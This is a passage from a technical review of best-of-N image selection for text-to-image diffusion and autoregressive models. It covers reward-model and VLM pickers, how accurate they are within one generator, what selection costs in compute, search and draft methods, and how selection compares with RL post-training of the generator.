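For example, the picker might score a pool of four images at 11.6, 11.2, 10.9 and 9.8, and a separate judge might find the first and third correct. For N = 1, the estimate is the share of correct images, 50 per cent. For N = 2, there are six possible pairs. The picker chooses the first image in three of them, the second in two and the third in one, so its choice is correct in four of the six pairs, or 67 per cent. For N = 3, its choice is correct in three of the four possible triples, or 75 per cent. For N = 4, there is only one possible batch and its choice is correct, so the estimate is 100 per cent.

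With larger pools nobody has to list the batches. Bhatnagar sorts the n images by the picker's score, highest first. The image at rank j wins exactly when the batch includes it and none of the j − 1 images above it, which happens with probability

C(n − j, N − 1) / C(n, N)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Multiplying each image's verdict by this probability and adding up gives the expected accuracy of best-of-N. Images with tied scores each receive the average verdict of their group, which is equivalent to breaking ties at random. The same sum works for graded quality: Wang and Ying average the highest reward over all subsets of 128 images per prompt.

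For a perfect picker the calculation is shorter. If c of the n images are correct, the estimate is

1 − C(n − c, N) / C(n, N)

In the pool of four, with two correct images, the subset estimate gives 83 per cent for N = 2. Putting the observed share of 0.5 into 1 − (1 − p)^N would give 75 per cent. That shortcut is too low on average because it allows the same image to appear twice in a batch. The subset estimate is correct on average for every N up to the size of the pool.

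Generating separate batches of 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 images would take 63 images per prompt and give only one result at each size. Bhatnagar's pools of 32 images give a value for every batch size from 1 to 32, and at most sizes that value is an average over many possible batches.

The smooth curve can look more certain than it is. All its points come from the same images, so an unusually good pool raises many of them together. Near N = n there are few different batches to average, and at N = n there is only one per prompt, as in the pool of four, where the 100 per cent comes from a single winner. Evening out the luck then takes many prompts. Bhatnagar shows the remaining uncertainty by repeatedly drawing a random set of prompts from the test set, with repeats allowed, and recomputing the curve each time.

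The method also requires independent images, which rules out chains such as CoHP's, and it can't be used for batches larger than the pool. Gui and colleagues warn against extending a rising curve past the pool size, because a fault in how the picker ranks the top 0.1% of images will rarely show up in a pool of 32.

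## How well reward models pick among images from one generator

The gain from choosing the top-scoring image in a batch depends on ρ, the correlation between the reward model's score and true quality among images for the same prompt. Most published tests of reward models compare images from different generators, so they don't measure ρ. Such images usually differ more, and in other ways, than sixteen images from one generator.

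### What the headline figures measure

Three of the results that Ma and colleagues report for HPSv3 answer three different questions:

| Result for HPSv3 | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| 76.9% accuracy on its own test set | Of two images from different generators, or a generated image and a photograph, how often does HPSv3 prefer the one that people prefer? |
| 66.8% accuracy on ImageReward's test set | How often does it do so for two images that users made with early versions of Stable Diffusion? |
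| Spearman correlation of 0.94 | Averaged over many prompts, does HPSv3 rank generators in the same order as people? (1 means the same order, 0 no relation.) |

None of these tests best-of-N directly, though the second comes closest. The other two can mislead. If people prefer generator A's images to generator B's 77 per cent of the time, a scorer that gives 10 to every image from A and 5 to every image from B will have an accuracy of 77 per cent and rank the two generators correctly. But it will give all sixteen images in a batch from A the same score, so best-of-16 will be no better than a single image.

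HPSv3 does more than recognise generators, but recognising them helps it score well on its test set. The test set pairs images from different generators, from Stable Diffusion 1.1 to Flux-dev, along with real photographs, and includes none of the Midjourney choices used in training. Ma and colleagues also aimed for 90 per cent agreement among the annotators of each pair, which favours pairs with an obvious winner.

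The correlation of 0.94 is even weaker evidence of how well a reward model picks images, because averaging hides the errors on individual images. Xu and colleagues ranked six generators by their average ImageReward score over 1,000 images each, and the order matched the human ranking, with a Spearman correlation of 1.00. On individual pairs of images, ImageReward agreed with annotators only 65.1 per cent of the time. Averaging 1,000 scores shrinks independent errors by a factor of about 32, but best-of-N selection relies on a single score for each image.

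### Accuracy within one generator

The most direct measurement comes from *HPSv3++* (2026), whose new dataset has six images per prompt, all generated by Qwen-Image. Annotators compared pairs twice, once for how well the images followed the prompt and once for aesthetic quality, which included anatomy and physical plausibility as well as beauty.

| Reward model | Different sources (HPSv3's test set) | Qwen-Image only, aesthetics | Qwen-Image only, prompt following |
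|---|---|---|---|
| HPSv3 | 76.9% | 74.5% | 73.3% |
| HPSv3 rebuilt on a newer VLM, Qwen3-VL | 77.6% | 67.2% | 67.4% |
| HPSv3++ | 86.7% | 79.1% | 88.1% |

The middle row shows that rebuilding HPSv3 on a newer VLM raised its accuracy across sources, the usual benchmark, by 0.7 points but lowered its accuracy within one generator by 7.3 points on aesthetics and 5.9 on prompt following. Someone who chose between the two versions by the usual benchmark would have chosen the version that was worse at picking Qwen-Image pictures.

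The figures for HPSv3 are probably too high, because HPSv3 helped to filter the labels. An automatic check discarded every pair on which both HPSv3 and a VLM disagreed with the human choice. This reduced the aesthetic pairs from about 164,000 to 117,000 and the prompt-following pairs from about 145,000 to 95,000. If the test pairs are typical of the dataset, restoring the discarded pairs, all of which HPSv3 got wrong, would lower its accuracy to about 53 per cent on aesthetics and 48 per cent on prompt following, where guessing gives 50.

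Some of the discarded labels were surely human mistakes, so these figures are too low. But the filter removed 29 per cent of the aesthetic choices and 34 per cent of the others, probably too many to be explained by carelessness alone. HPSv3's real accuracy on Qwen-Image could be anywhere from near chance to about 75 per cent.

That range matters a great deal for selection. If score and quality are jointly normal, accuracy on random pairs of images from one generator and prompt is

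accuracy = 1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π

An accuracy of 74.5 per cent then corresponds to a correlation of ρ = 0.70, and choosing the best of 16 images would raise quality, as perceived by annotators, by 1.23 standard deviations. At 53 per cent, ρ is 0.09 and the gain is 0.17. Careless or inconsistent choices by annotators lower the measured accuracy, so the correlation with a more careful judgement could be higher.

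HPSv3++ has a different advantage in this test because it trained on about 190,000 pairs from the same dataset. That training exposed it to Qwen-Image's typical faults and to labels from the same annotation process, so its lead may shrink on another generator's images.

Results on ImageReward's older test set, whose image pairs come from early Stable Diffusion, give some reason to expect this. Accuracy there has barely improved in three years. ImageReward itself scored 65.1 per cent in 2023, while HPSv3 scores 66.8 and HPSv3++ 66.0. DiT-Reward, the 2026 reward model built from a generator, reaches 67.0 per cent according to Yang and colleagues, and 77.6 on HPSv3's test set. Accuracy on that set, which compares images from different sources, has risen from 58.6 per cent for ImageReward to 86.7 for HPSv3++.

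Results can also differ for the same model on the same test set. Ma and colleagues report a score of 72.8 per cent for HPSv3 on PickScore's test set, but Yang and colleagues ran the released model with PickScore's official protocol and found 65.1 per cent. That protocol gives half a point when only the user or only the model rates a pair a tie, and a random scorer gets 56.8 per cent. The test pairs mix several generators and guidance settings, so neither figure measures selection within one generator.

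### Early tests of picking, 2023 and 2024

The tests closest to best-of-N date from 2023 and 2024 and used generators that are now old. Their absolute figures are outdated, but the tests still show how reward models perform when choosing from a whole batch.

Xu and colleagues collected 371 prompts with eight images each and asked annotators to mark the best and the worst. They then checked where each scorer had ranked those two images:

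| Scorer | Human best ranked first | Human best in top four | Human worst ranked last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 12.5% | 50% | 12.5% |
| CLIP | 27.2% | 78.2% | 29.7% |
| HPS | 39.9% | 83.3% | 47.2% |
| PickScore | 38.3% | 84.1% | 46.4% |
| ImageReward | 39.6% | 90.8% | 49.1% |

ImageReward picked the annotators' favourite about three times as often as random guessing would, but missed it for six prompts in ten. A miss may matter little if the chosen image was nearly as good, but the test did not record how much worse it was. The three preference models found the best image almost equally often, with HPS ahead of ImageReward by one prompt. ImageReward's advantage was that it rarely ranked the favourite in the bottom half. All three were better at identifying the worst image than the best, perhaps because a badly distorted body is easier to recognise than a small difference in quality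 between good images.

Xu and colleagues also ran plain best-of-64 with Stable Diffusion 1.4 and had people compare the winners with the generator's ordinary output. On prompts from real users, ImageReward's choice won 73.3 per cent of the time, PickScore's 72.2 and HPS's 67.2. A perfect picker would have won about 98 per cent. For a reward model with ImageReward's accuracy of 65.1 per cent, the normal model predicts about 79 per cent, which is roughly right but slightly too high. The gap could be because the accuracy test used different prompts and images.

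PickScore was tested on even larger batches of a hundred images, which combined five starting noises with twenty rewordings of the user's prompt. Kirstain and colleagues reported that PickScore's choice won 71.4 per cent of the time against an image made from the unaltered prompt and 82.0 per cent against a random image from the same batch. The higher figure suggests that the rewordings made a typical image worse, so some of PickScore's success came from avoiding bad wordings. Its choice also won 71.3 per cent of the time against CLIP's choice from the same batch and 85.1 per cent against that of an aesthetics predictor, which scores the image without using the prompt.

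Li, Lin and colleagues ran a cleaner test in *Evaluating and Improving Compositional Text-to-Visual Generation* (2024). They generated nine images for each of 800 prompts with DALL-E 3 and another nine with SD-XL. Three annotators rated how well each image matched its prompt, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (exactly). With these 43,200 ratings, they could look up how people had rated the image any selection method chose, and compare it with the highest-rated image in the batch. Their own scorer, VQAScore, is a VLM that answers a yes-or-no question about each image.

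| Picker | DALL-E 3, best of 3 | DALL-E 3, best of 9 | SD-XL, best of 3 | SD-XL, best of 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 4.11 | 4.11 | 3.48 | 3.48 |
| CLIP | 4.13 | 4.09 | 3.53 | 3.55 |
| ImageReward | 4.16 | 4.15 | 3.59 | 3.62 |
| PickScore | 4.16 | 4.17 | 3.60 | 3.64 |
| VQAScore | 4.23 | 4.33 | 3.62 | 3.75 |
| Perfect picker | 4.46 | 4.68 | 3.84 | 4.12 |

VQAScore's advantage over other models such as PickScore and ImageReward depends heavily on the generator, the number of images and the prompt, though Li and colleagues summarise it as two to three times as effective. Choosing among nine DALL-E 3 images, VQAScore raised the rating by 0.22, about four times PickScore's gain and five times ImageReward's. With nine SD-XL images, its gain was less than twice theirs, and with three it was only slightly ahead. On DALL-E 3 prompts that asked only for objects, scenes, attributes and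 simple relations, VQAScore and PickScore tied at 4.71. VQAScore's lead with DALL-E 3 came from harder prompts that involved counting, comparison or negation.

The test also suited VQAScore because annotators rated only how well each image matched the prompt, which VQAScore estimates. PickScore and ImageReward learned from human choices that also reflected how attractive the images were. PickScore may have chosen more attractive images, but that would not have raised its score on this test.

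With nine images, VQAScore achieved 39 per cent of the perfect picker's gain for DALL-E 3 and 42 per cent for SD-XL. In the normal model this share equals ρ, so ρ would be around 0.4. The true value is probably somewhat higher, because the perfect picker chose images by the same ratings used to measure its success. Its gain therefore includes some ratings that were high by chance, and overstates what any picker could achieve.

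### How a vision-language model picks

VQAScore works much like the VLM scorer of Su and colleagues. It scores each image by the probability that a model answers "Yes" to the question "Does this figure show '{text}'? Please answer yes or no", with the prompt in place of {text}. If three images get 0.62, 0.91 and 0.85, it keeps the second, whereas a plain yes or no would leave the last two tied.

Li and colleagues used a VLM trained on 665,000 public examples of questions about images. The VLM scores each image separately, so the order of the batch cannot affect the results. But the question covers only whether the image shows what the prompt describes. When several images clearly do, their probabilities may all be close to 1, and the remaining differences need not reflect which image people would like most.

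A VLM can also compare images directly. The program gives it the prompt and two images, has it pick the better one, and then pairs the winner with the next image. A batch of 16 takes 15 comparisons. The program can also show the VLM the whole batch at once and have it pick the best. Seeing images side by side may help with small differences, but it makes the result depend on their order. VLMs tend to pick the first acceptable image, even if a better one follows.

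A VLM that picks the first acceptable image it sees would waste most of a large batch. Suppose image quality is normally distributed and 40 per cent of a generator's images for a prompt are acceptable. The VLM's pick is then a random draw from the top 40 per cent, which is on average 0.97 standard deviations better than the average image. A perfect picker would gain 1.77 standard deviations from a batch of 16 and 2.34 from a batch of 64. The VLM's gain would stay at 0.97 because it would already have accepted an image before reaching the extra ones.

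Shuffling the images stops position bias from favouring particular seeds, but does not make the VLM consider images later in the list. For pairs, the program can query the VLM twice, swapping the images the second time, and count a win only when both answers pick the same image. This doubles the number of comparisons and leaves some pairs undecided.

### What pickers overlook

Reward models built on CLIP and BLIP tend to underrate richly detailed images. A likely reason is that both networks learned to match pictures with captions, and a short prompt mentions few of the things in a detailed picture. If the prompt is "a castle on a hill", banners, ivy and a market below the walls can make the picture more attractive but weaken its match with the prompt, so the reward model would favour a plainer castle from the same batch.

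Results on HPSv3's test set are consistent with this, although they compare images from different sources. CLIP without preference training agrees with people on 65.1 per cent of the pairs in the older HPSv2 test set but only 48.6 per cent in HPSv3's, slightly worse than guessing. The HPSv3 set includes newer generators and high-quality photographs. Preference training helps, but a CLIP network that Ma and colleagues trained in the same way as HPSv3 still reached only 63.5 per cent, against 76.9 for the VLM with seven billion parameters. A VLM with two billion reached 66.3, so switching from CLIP to a VLM helps little unless the VLM is large enough.

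Reward models may also miss small faults. Ma and colleagues shrink training images to 448 × 448 pixels, about a fifth of the pixels in a 1,024 × 1,024 image. A malformed finger may be hard to see at that size, and such faults often distinguish the images in a modern generator's batch. Li and colleagues found similar weaknesses when they examined cases where VQAScore and people disagreed. VQAScore missed objects that filled only a small part of the picture, miscounted large groups, and misread ambiguous prompts, for example by taking "two shoes" to mean two pairs.

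### How far people agree

No reward model can match everyone's choice when people disagree. Xu and colleagues had several annotators judge the same 778 pairs of images, and two annotators chose the same image only 65.3 per cent of the time. ImageReward agreed with an annotator equally often.

A picker may be able to match people's choices more than 65.3 per cent of the time, depending on how people's disagreement is spread across the pairs. If 78 per cent of people preferred the same image in every pair, two people would agree about 65 per cent of the time (0.78² + 0.22²), but a picker that always chose the majority's favourite would match a random person 78 per cent of the time. If instead everyone agreed on 31 per cent of pairs and split evenly on the rest, two people would still agree about 65 per cent of the time, and no picker could match a random person more often than that. The limit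 for these images therefore lies between 65 and 78 per cent. This may be why even the newest reward models, HPSv3++ and DiT-Reward, score only 66 and 67 per cent on ImageReward's test set.

Annotators agree more often on which image is better when the images differ more. Ma and colleagues report average agreement of 76.5 per cent for HPSv3's dataset, which ranges widely from early generators' images to professional photographs, and 59.9 per cent for HPSv2's. Pairs from one modern generator are probably harder to agree on than HPSv3's, because in few of them is one image obviously worse.

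People also predict one another's choices imperfectly. Kirstain and colleagues asked friends and colleagues to predict which image the app's users had chosen. These judges scored 68.0 per cent on the scale where guessing gives 56.8, and PickScore scored 70.5. The judges did not know what the user had in mind, and a reward model has no access to that information either. Someone who wants an image for their own purpose can therefore use a reward model to shorten the list and make the final choice themselves. In the test with eight images per prompt, keeping ImageReward's top four would have retained the annotators' favourite 91 per cent of the time, compared with 40 per cent for keeping only its first choice.

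## Measured gains and costs as the batch grows

Extra compute can be used to run more denoising steps on one image or to generate more images. Ma, Tong and colleagues (2025) compared the two in *Inference-Time Scaling for Diffusion Models beyond Scaling Denoising Steps*. Extra steps stopped helping after a few dozen, but choosing among more starting noises kept raising the scores. More steps trace the path from a starting noise more accurately, but the path still leads to much the same picture. Xie, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *SANA 1.5*, saw this in their own generator, where 50 steps gave no visible improvement over 20 and objects that started in the wrong place stayed there.

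### Quality against batch size

Ma, Tong and colleagues tested FLUX.1-dev on DrawBench, a general set of 200 prompts, with 30 steps per image. Their pickers were an aesthetics predictor, CLIP, ImageReward and an ensemble that ranks the images by all three scores and keeps the one with the best average rank. The judge was a separate model, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, which graded each chosen image from 0 to 100 on five qualities, including accuracy to the prompt and visual quality. Single images averaged 84.3. The table shows the grades for best-of-96 and for two kinds of guided search, explained further below, that used the same number of passes through the generator:

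| Picker | Best-of-96 | Zero-order search | Path search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aesthetics predictor | 86.0 | 85.9 | 85.9 |
| CLIP | 86.2 | 85.5 | 85.5 |
| ImageReward | 87.1 | 86.2 | 86.3 |
| Ensemble | 88.2 | 87.3 | 86.8 |

Every selection method improved the grades, and the ensemble improved them most, by 3.9 points. That gain is hard to interpret on a scale where an ordinary image already gets 84, and no people judged the images.

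Xie and colleagues selected from a much larger batch of 2,048 images per prompt. They used GenEval, a benchmark of 553 prompts that ask for particular objects, counts, colours and positions, with software that checks whether each image complies. The score of their 4.8-billion-parameter generator, SANA 1.5, rose from 0.81 to 0.96, and that of the much older Stable Diffusion 1.5 rose from 0.42 to 0.87. Scores on prompts about position improved most, from 0.59 to 0.96 for SANA 1.5 and from 0.04 to 0.75 for Stable Diffusion 1.5.

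Xie and colleagues selected images with VILA-Judge, a small VLM they had trained on about two million images labeled yes or no by GenEval's checking software, which also scored the test. They kept the test prompts out of the training data, but VILA-Judge still learned to predict GenEval's verdicts, including its mistakes. The result shows that a batch of 2,048 images almost always includes some that pass GenEval. It is weaker evidence that people would find the chosen images more correct.

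Xie and colleagues describe the growth as logarithmic, which would mean that each doubling of the batch adds about the same amount, but in the published figures later doublings add less. According to NVIDIA's *Inference Time Scaling for SANA-1.5*, the documentation for the released code, 32 candidates lift SANA 1.5 above 0.90. The first five doublings therefore add at least nine points, and the next six add at most six. Some flattening is inevitable on a right-or-wrong test whose prompts differ in difficulty. NVIDIA also says the procedure keeps the top four of the 2,048 images, so 0.96 is not the accuracy of a single selected image.

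The most detailed curve comes from Riise, Kaya and Papadopoulos (2025), in *Visual Autoregressive Models Beat Diffusion Models on Inference Time Scaling*. They generated 500 images for each DrawBench prompt with Infinity-2B, which builds an image from tokens in 13 stages, from coarse to fine. The expected best score grew as α log N + β, where N is the batch size and α and β are constants for each scorer. The same scorer was used to select and evaluate the images, so the curve describes the spread of scores rather than image quality.

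Normally distributed scores would give a slightly different curve, in which each doubling adds a little less than the one before. Riise and colleagues also report scores for batches of 54, 195 and 390, which allow a comparison. The table shows what share of the gain from 390 images the smaller batches had already achieved, next to the shares that the two formulas predict:

| Batch size | ImageReward | Aesthetics | CLIP | Predicted, normal scores | Predicted, logarithm |
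|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 54 | 81% | 76% | 78% | 77% | 67% |
| 195 | 93% | 90% | 89% | 92% | 88% |

At 54 images, the normal prediction is clearly closer to the measured averages for all three scorers, while at 195 the two predictions are too similar to tell apart. The expected maximum m_N, calculated earlier for normal scores, therefore describes these averages well. Fitting a logarithm to small batches and extending it to large ones overestimates the gains.

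When the judge was separate from the picker, the gains depended heavily on the picker. Riise and colleagues tested best-of-195 selection on T2I-CompBench++, a benchmark of 1,800 prompts with its own automatic checks. ImageReward raised the score for colours from 0.75 to 0.84, but the score for spatial relations only from 0.26 to 0.27. LLaVA-OneVision, a seven-billion-parameter VLM, reached 0.82 for colours and 0.36 for spatial relations. A picker that can't recognise a correct layout will barely improve the spatial score, even with 195 images to choose from. ImageReward's small lead on colours may be partly because the benchmark checks colours with a version of BLIP, the network on which ImageReward is built.

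### What a batch costs

The full cost of selection is

cost = N × (generation + decoding + scoring)

where decoding is the single pass that turns a finished latent into pixels. Many comparisons count only passes through the generator and so leave out the last two terms.

Depending on the reward model, scoring an image can take very little time or more than half as long as generating it. On an H100 graphics processor, Riise and colleagues measured about 800 milliseconds to generate an image with Infinity-2B, 14 to score it with CLIP, 25 with ImageReward and 500 with LLaVA-OneVision. Generating and scoring a batch of 16 therefore takes 13.2 seconds with ImageReward and 20.8 with LLaVA-OneVision, which is long enough to generate and score 25 images with ImageReward. Under the normal model, LLaVA-OneVision justifies the extra time only if its correlation with true quality is at least 11 per cent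 higher than ImageReward's, for example 0.56 against 0.50.

At these speeds, the VLM takes as long as generation once it makes 1.6 calls per image. Comparing images in pairs, with each pair shown in both orders to cancel position bias, requires almost two calls per image and therefore takes longer than generation. If an image took only 100 milliseconds to generate, a single call to LLaVA-OneVision would take five times as long. SANA 1.5, by contrast, combines a large generator with a small picker. Xie and colleagues count 49,140 billion operations to generate each image and 9,036 billion to judge and compare it, so scoring adds 18 per cent to the computation.

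A larger picker can make the result worse when time is limited. In *Flash-BoN*, Rawal, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026) gave VLMs of different sizes the same time per prompt. The model with 7 billion parameters beat both the one with 3 billion, which could not reliably tell the candidates apart, and the one with 72 billion, which was so slow that it had far fewer candidates to choose from.

### Dropping weak candidates early

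Stopping weak candidates early would reduce the computation needed for a batch, but the saving depends on how early the reward model can identify them. In the 40-step test by Xu and colleagues, ImageReward generally separated good images from bad only after step 30. Finishing only the best quarter of N images from that point takes 30N + 10N/4 = 32.5N steps instead of 40N, a saving of 19 per cent. Selecting the best quarter at step 10 would save 56 per cent, but all the scores were still low at that stage, so the choice would be close to random.

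Scoring unfinished images is difficult because ordinary reward models are trained only on finished ones, while a generator's early steps settle the rough layout and leave the detail to later steps. Methods usually score the generator's running estimate of the final image instead, as Xu and colleagues did. When much noise remains, this estimate is blurry, close to an average of the many images that could still emerge. A method may therefore drop a candidate for a flaw that later steps would have corrected, or keep one that later develops a flaw, such as a sixth finger.

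A reward model trained on noisy images might rank such images better. DiT-Reward is built from a generator, which is a suitable starting point, but Yang and colleagues apply it only to almost finished latents, so it saves no generation steps. Rawal and colleagues suggest training models to compare rough drafts as future work.

### Searching around good candidates

Guided search uses scores to decide where to look next. Zero-order search starts from one random noise sample, tries several others a fixed distance away, moves to the best and repeats. Path search adds fresh noise to half-finished images, continues from each version and keeps the most promising. In the FLUX test above, Gemini graded both below best-of-96 with every picker, though the differences were tiny with the aesthetics predictor. Ma, Tong and colleagues attribute this to the methods' narrow range. Both use many passes to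 improve a starting point that may be mediocre, whereas independent draws can come from anywhere in the generator's range.

This result is another reason not to assume that Chain-of-Human-Preference, which also refines a winning image, beats generating a larger batch. The comparison is indirect because Chain-of-Human-Preference blends a finished image with noise.

Counting only generator passes understates the computation in guided search, because many of these methods call the picker repeatedly during a run. Rawal and colleagues therefore compared methods at equal wall-clock time, up to 300 seconds per prompt on H200 processors. The generators were FLUX.1-dev and two sizes of Wan 2.1, video models that can also make still images. The picker was Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a VLM, and each of the three benchmarks had its own separate judge.

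Besides zero-order search, they tested two methods that score unfinished images. Breadth-first search runs a group of candidates together and, at intervals, replaces the weak ones with copies of the strong ones. Depth-first search goes back several steps and tries again when a candidate scores badly. With an equal number of passes, breadth-first search came out slightly ahead of best-of-N on the smaller Wan model. With equal time, best-of-N beat all three methods on every combination of generator and benchmark. These are the average scores over the 300 seconds on one of the benchmarks, GenAI-Bench, where the judge is VQAScore:

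| Method | Wan 2.1, 1.3B | Wan 2.1, 14B | FLUX.1-dev |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breadth-first search | 0.50 | 0.43 | 0.44 |
| Depth-first search | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| Zero-order search | 0.52 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Best-of-N | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Flash-BoN | 0.66 | 0.68 | 0.68 |

The averages exaggerate the differences in final quality because they seem to score the wait for the first images at or near zero. On FLUX, best-of-N scores 0.727 after 90 seconds but averages only about 0.59 over the whole period. Unless the score fell afterwards, it averaged 0.28 or less during the first 90 seconds. Part of each method's lead therefore comes from delivering its first images sooner.

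Guided search is also at a disadvantage because it calls a slow picker repeatedly. With a picker as fast as ImageReward, those calls would take much less time and the gap might shrink. Speed doesn't explain the whole gap, though. Rawal and colleagues found that the copies in breadth-first search converged on almost identical pictures, leaving the picker little to choose between.

### Cheap drafts

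Flash-BoN, the method in the last row, keeps the independent draws of best-of-N but makes each one more cheaply. It generates a large pool of drafts, has the VLM choose one, and completes only that one with full computation. Each draft uses three shortcuts:

- It stops before the last step.
- It skips a few of the network's layers.
- At most steps, it predicts the output of the remaining layers from their recent outputs instead of computing it.

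The prediction continues the recent trend. If the steps are evenly spaced and a value in a layer's output was h₁ at the last step, h₂ at the one before and h₃ before that, the predicted value is

2.5 h₁ − 2 h₂ + 0.5 h₃

A value that went from 1.0 to 1.4 to 1.6 has been rising more and more slowly, so the formula gives 1.7.

The three shortcuts need tuning. Rawal and colleagues spend about three hours per generator searching for settings that make the drafts as fast as possible while keeping them similar to the full images. With random settings, the smaller Wan model averaged 0.55, compared with 0.65 for best-of-N, because the drafts were too poor for the picker to rank. Early stopping alone scored 0.62, also slightly worse than best-of-N.

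With the tuned settings, drafts hardly stop early. They run for 48 or 49 steps, apparently out of 50, and save time mainly by computing the full network only every third to fifth step. On the smaller Wan model, this makes drafts about four times as fast to generate as full images. Flash-BoN therefore ranks nearly complete pictures, which avoids most of the trouble with early previews but leaves few steps in which full computation could repair the chosen draft.

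A large pool makes it harder to pick the best draft. When the VLM gave each draft a whole-number grade, several drafts tied for the top grade for more than 80 per cent of prompts, and at least 20 tied for roughly 30 per cent of prompts. The choice among tied drafts was then random. Flash-BoN discards the lower-graded half and turns the remaining grades into starting ratings. The VLM then compares drafts with similar ratings, and each result adjusts both ratings. Flash-BoN discards the lower-rated half, has the VLM compare every remaining pair, and keeps the draft with the highest final rating. For a pool of 64, this takes 64 calls for grading, 48 for the first comparisons and 120 for the final ones, or 232 in total. That is well above the paper's estimate of about one and a half calls per draft, but far below the 2,016 needed to compare all pairs.

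On GenAI-Bench, Flash-BoN matched best-of-N's 300-second score in about 90 seconds on the smaller Wan model and about 160 seconds on FLUX.1-dev. On FLUX.1-schnell, a distilled four-step generator, it matched best-of-N's 150-second score in 20 seconds. The gains in quality at a fixed time were more modest. After 90 seconds, Flash-BoN scored 0.731 against best-of-N's 0.709 on the smaller Wan model, and 0.754 against 0.727 on FLUX.1-dev. Drafts helped most with prompts about layout and least with counting and attributes such as colour, where the deciding details are harder to see in a rough image.

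### Beam search in autoregressive models

Generators that build an image from tokens can save computation in another way, by computing early tokens once for all the images that share them. Riise and colleagues do this with beam search on Infinity, which generates an image in 13 stages. At each stage, the program continues each of three partial images in five ways. It then completes all 15 and scores the finished images, so the reward model never has to score a preview. The three continuations whose finished images scored highest go on to the next stage.

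Beam search scores 15 × 13 = 195 images. Images from the first stage need 13 passes each, those from the second need 12, and so on, for a total of 15 × (13 + 12 + … + 1) = 1,365 passes. Generating 195 independent images takes 195 × 13 = 2,535 passes, so beam search uses 46 per cent fewer.

The saving in time is probably much smaller. Beam search mostly avoids passes at the coarse stages, and all 195 images still go through the last and finest stage, which has the most tokens. All 195 also need scoring, which takes about 98 seconds with LLaVA-OneVision regardless of how the images were generated.

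Beam search also scored higher on the picker's own measure. With ImageReward as both picker and scorer, it reached 1.59 with 195 images, against 1.48 for best-of-195 and 1.52 for best-of-390. The differences were smaller on the separate T2I-CompBench++ checks. With ImageReward as the picker, beam search beat best-of-195 by 0.03 on spatial relations, and matched it or beat it by 0.01 on the other five categories. With LLaVA-OneVision as the picker, it scored 0.03 higher on shape and on counting, but 0.01 lower on colour.

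### Choosing a batch size

When images are slow to generate, a small batch with a strong picker makes sense. In Xie and colleagues' timings, FLUX.1-dev took 23 seconds per image on one A100 processor. If the picker's correlation with true quality is 0.5, going from 4 images to 16 adds 0.37 standard deviations of quality and takes another four and a half minutes. Going from 16 to 64 adds only 0.29 and takes another 18 minutes. Half a second of scoring adds little to the 23 seconds of generation, so a heavy VLM is practical. Drafts are also attractive if someone has already tuned them for the generator.

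Ma, Tong and colleagues also used the ensemble to pick among images from PixArt-Σ, a much smaller model than FLUX. This took roughly 9 per cent of the compute that FLUX needs for a single image, and the chosen images scored 85.6 in Gemini's grading, against 84.3 for FLUX without selection.

When images are fast to generate, the batch can be larger, but the selection method has to be chosen more carefully. The smallest SANA model takes 0.9 seconds per image, so a batch of 64 is ready in about a minute. With a faster generator that takes 100 milliseconds per image, generating 64 images and scoring them all with LLaVA-OneVision would take 38 seconds. Using ImageReward to select four finalists and LLaVA-OneVision to choose among them would cut the total to about 10 seconds. This works only if ImageReward keeps the right images, which is doubtful for prompts about layout, given its results on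 spatial relations.

When a prompt has a definite requirement, a program can generate fewer images by stopping as soon as the picker accepts one, but it still needs an upper limit because some prompts may never produce an acceptable image. At the speed Xie and colleagues report for SANA 1.5, generating 2,048 images for one prompt would take an A100 more than two hours, and going from 32 images to 2,048 adds at most six points on GenEval.

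## Selection compared with training the generator on the reward

Best-of-16 requires generating sixteen images for every prompt. RL post-training changes the generator's weights so that its images earn a higher reward. This training takes a lot of compute once, but adds none to the generation of each image afterward.

*Aligning Text-to-Image Models using Human Feedback* (2023) compared a fine-tuned version of Stable Diffusion with the original model plus selection, which kept the four highest-scoring of 16 images. For matching the prompt, the fine-tuned version won two thirds of the raters' votes in 20 per cent of comparisons, and selection did so in 10 per cent. For image fidelity, the fine-tuned version did so in 3 per cent and selection in 20 per cent. Training therefore produced images that matched the prompt somewhat better but were of noticeably lower quality. The test covered only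 one batch size, and both methods have improved since.

### How many images is one trained image worth?

Bhatnagar expresses the comparison as an exchange rate, the smallest N at which best-of-N from the original generator, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, is correct as often as a single image from the trained version. The trained version is a public checkpoint made with Flow-GRPO, a reinforcement learning method for flow models, using GenEval's checking software as the reward. Training raised the GenEval score from 0.63 to 0.95. Both versions take the same time per image.

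The 398 test prompts are new but worded like GenEval's. In 258 of them, the objects are ones the reward can recognise, but in harder combinations than in the training prompts, such as three books and four bottles. The other 140 use everyday objects that the reward can't recognise.

Two automatic judges must both pass an image. The VLM judge, Qwen3-VL-8B, answers separate questions about each object, count, colour and position. The detector judge finds the objects with an object detector and classifies their colours with CLIP, much as the reward does. The main picker is a different VLM, InternVL3.5-8B, which scores each image by its probability of answering "yes", as VQAScore does.

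Bhatnagar fixed the picker, the batch size of 16 and the single main test before generating any test images. The plan is recorded in a time-stamped commit in a private repository, which is harder for outsiders to check than a public registration.

| What the user receives | Correct, by both judges |
|---|---|
| One image from the original | 41.2% |
| Best of 16, PickScore | 46.5% |
| Best of 16, CLIP | 47.2% |
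| Best of 16, VLM picker | 58.8% |
| Best of 32, VLM picker | 60.3% |
| One image from the trained generator | 68.0% |
| Best of 16, perfect picker | 75.6% |
| Best of 16 from the trained generator, VLM picker | 77.8% |

In the planned test, the VLM's pick from 16 images scored 9.3 points lower than a single image from the trained generator (95 per cent interval 5.7 to 12.8). A perfect picker would have matched the trained generator with about 7.5 images (5.9 to 10.0). So the batches usually contained a correct image, but the VLM often failed to pick it. The VLM achieved about half of the perfect picker's gain, while PickScore, a model of general human preference, achieved 15 per cent.

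A better picker might close the gap, but increasing the picker's size alone did little. Of two VLM pickers from the same family, the one with 14 billion parameters reached 61.8 per cent and the one with 38 billion reached 59.6 per cent.

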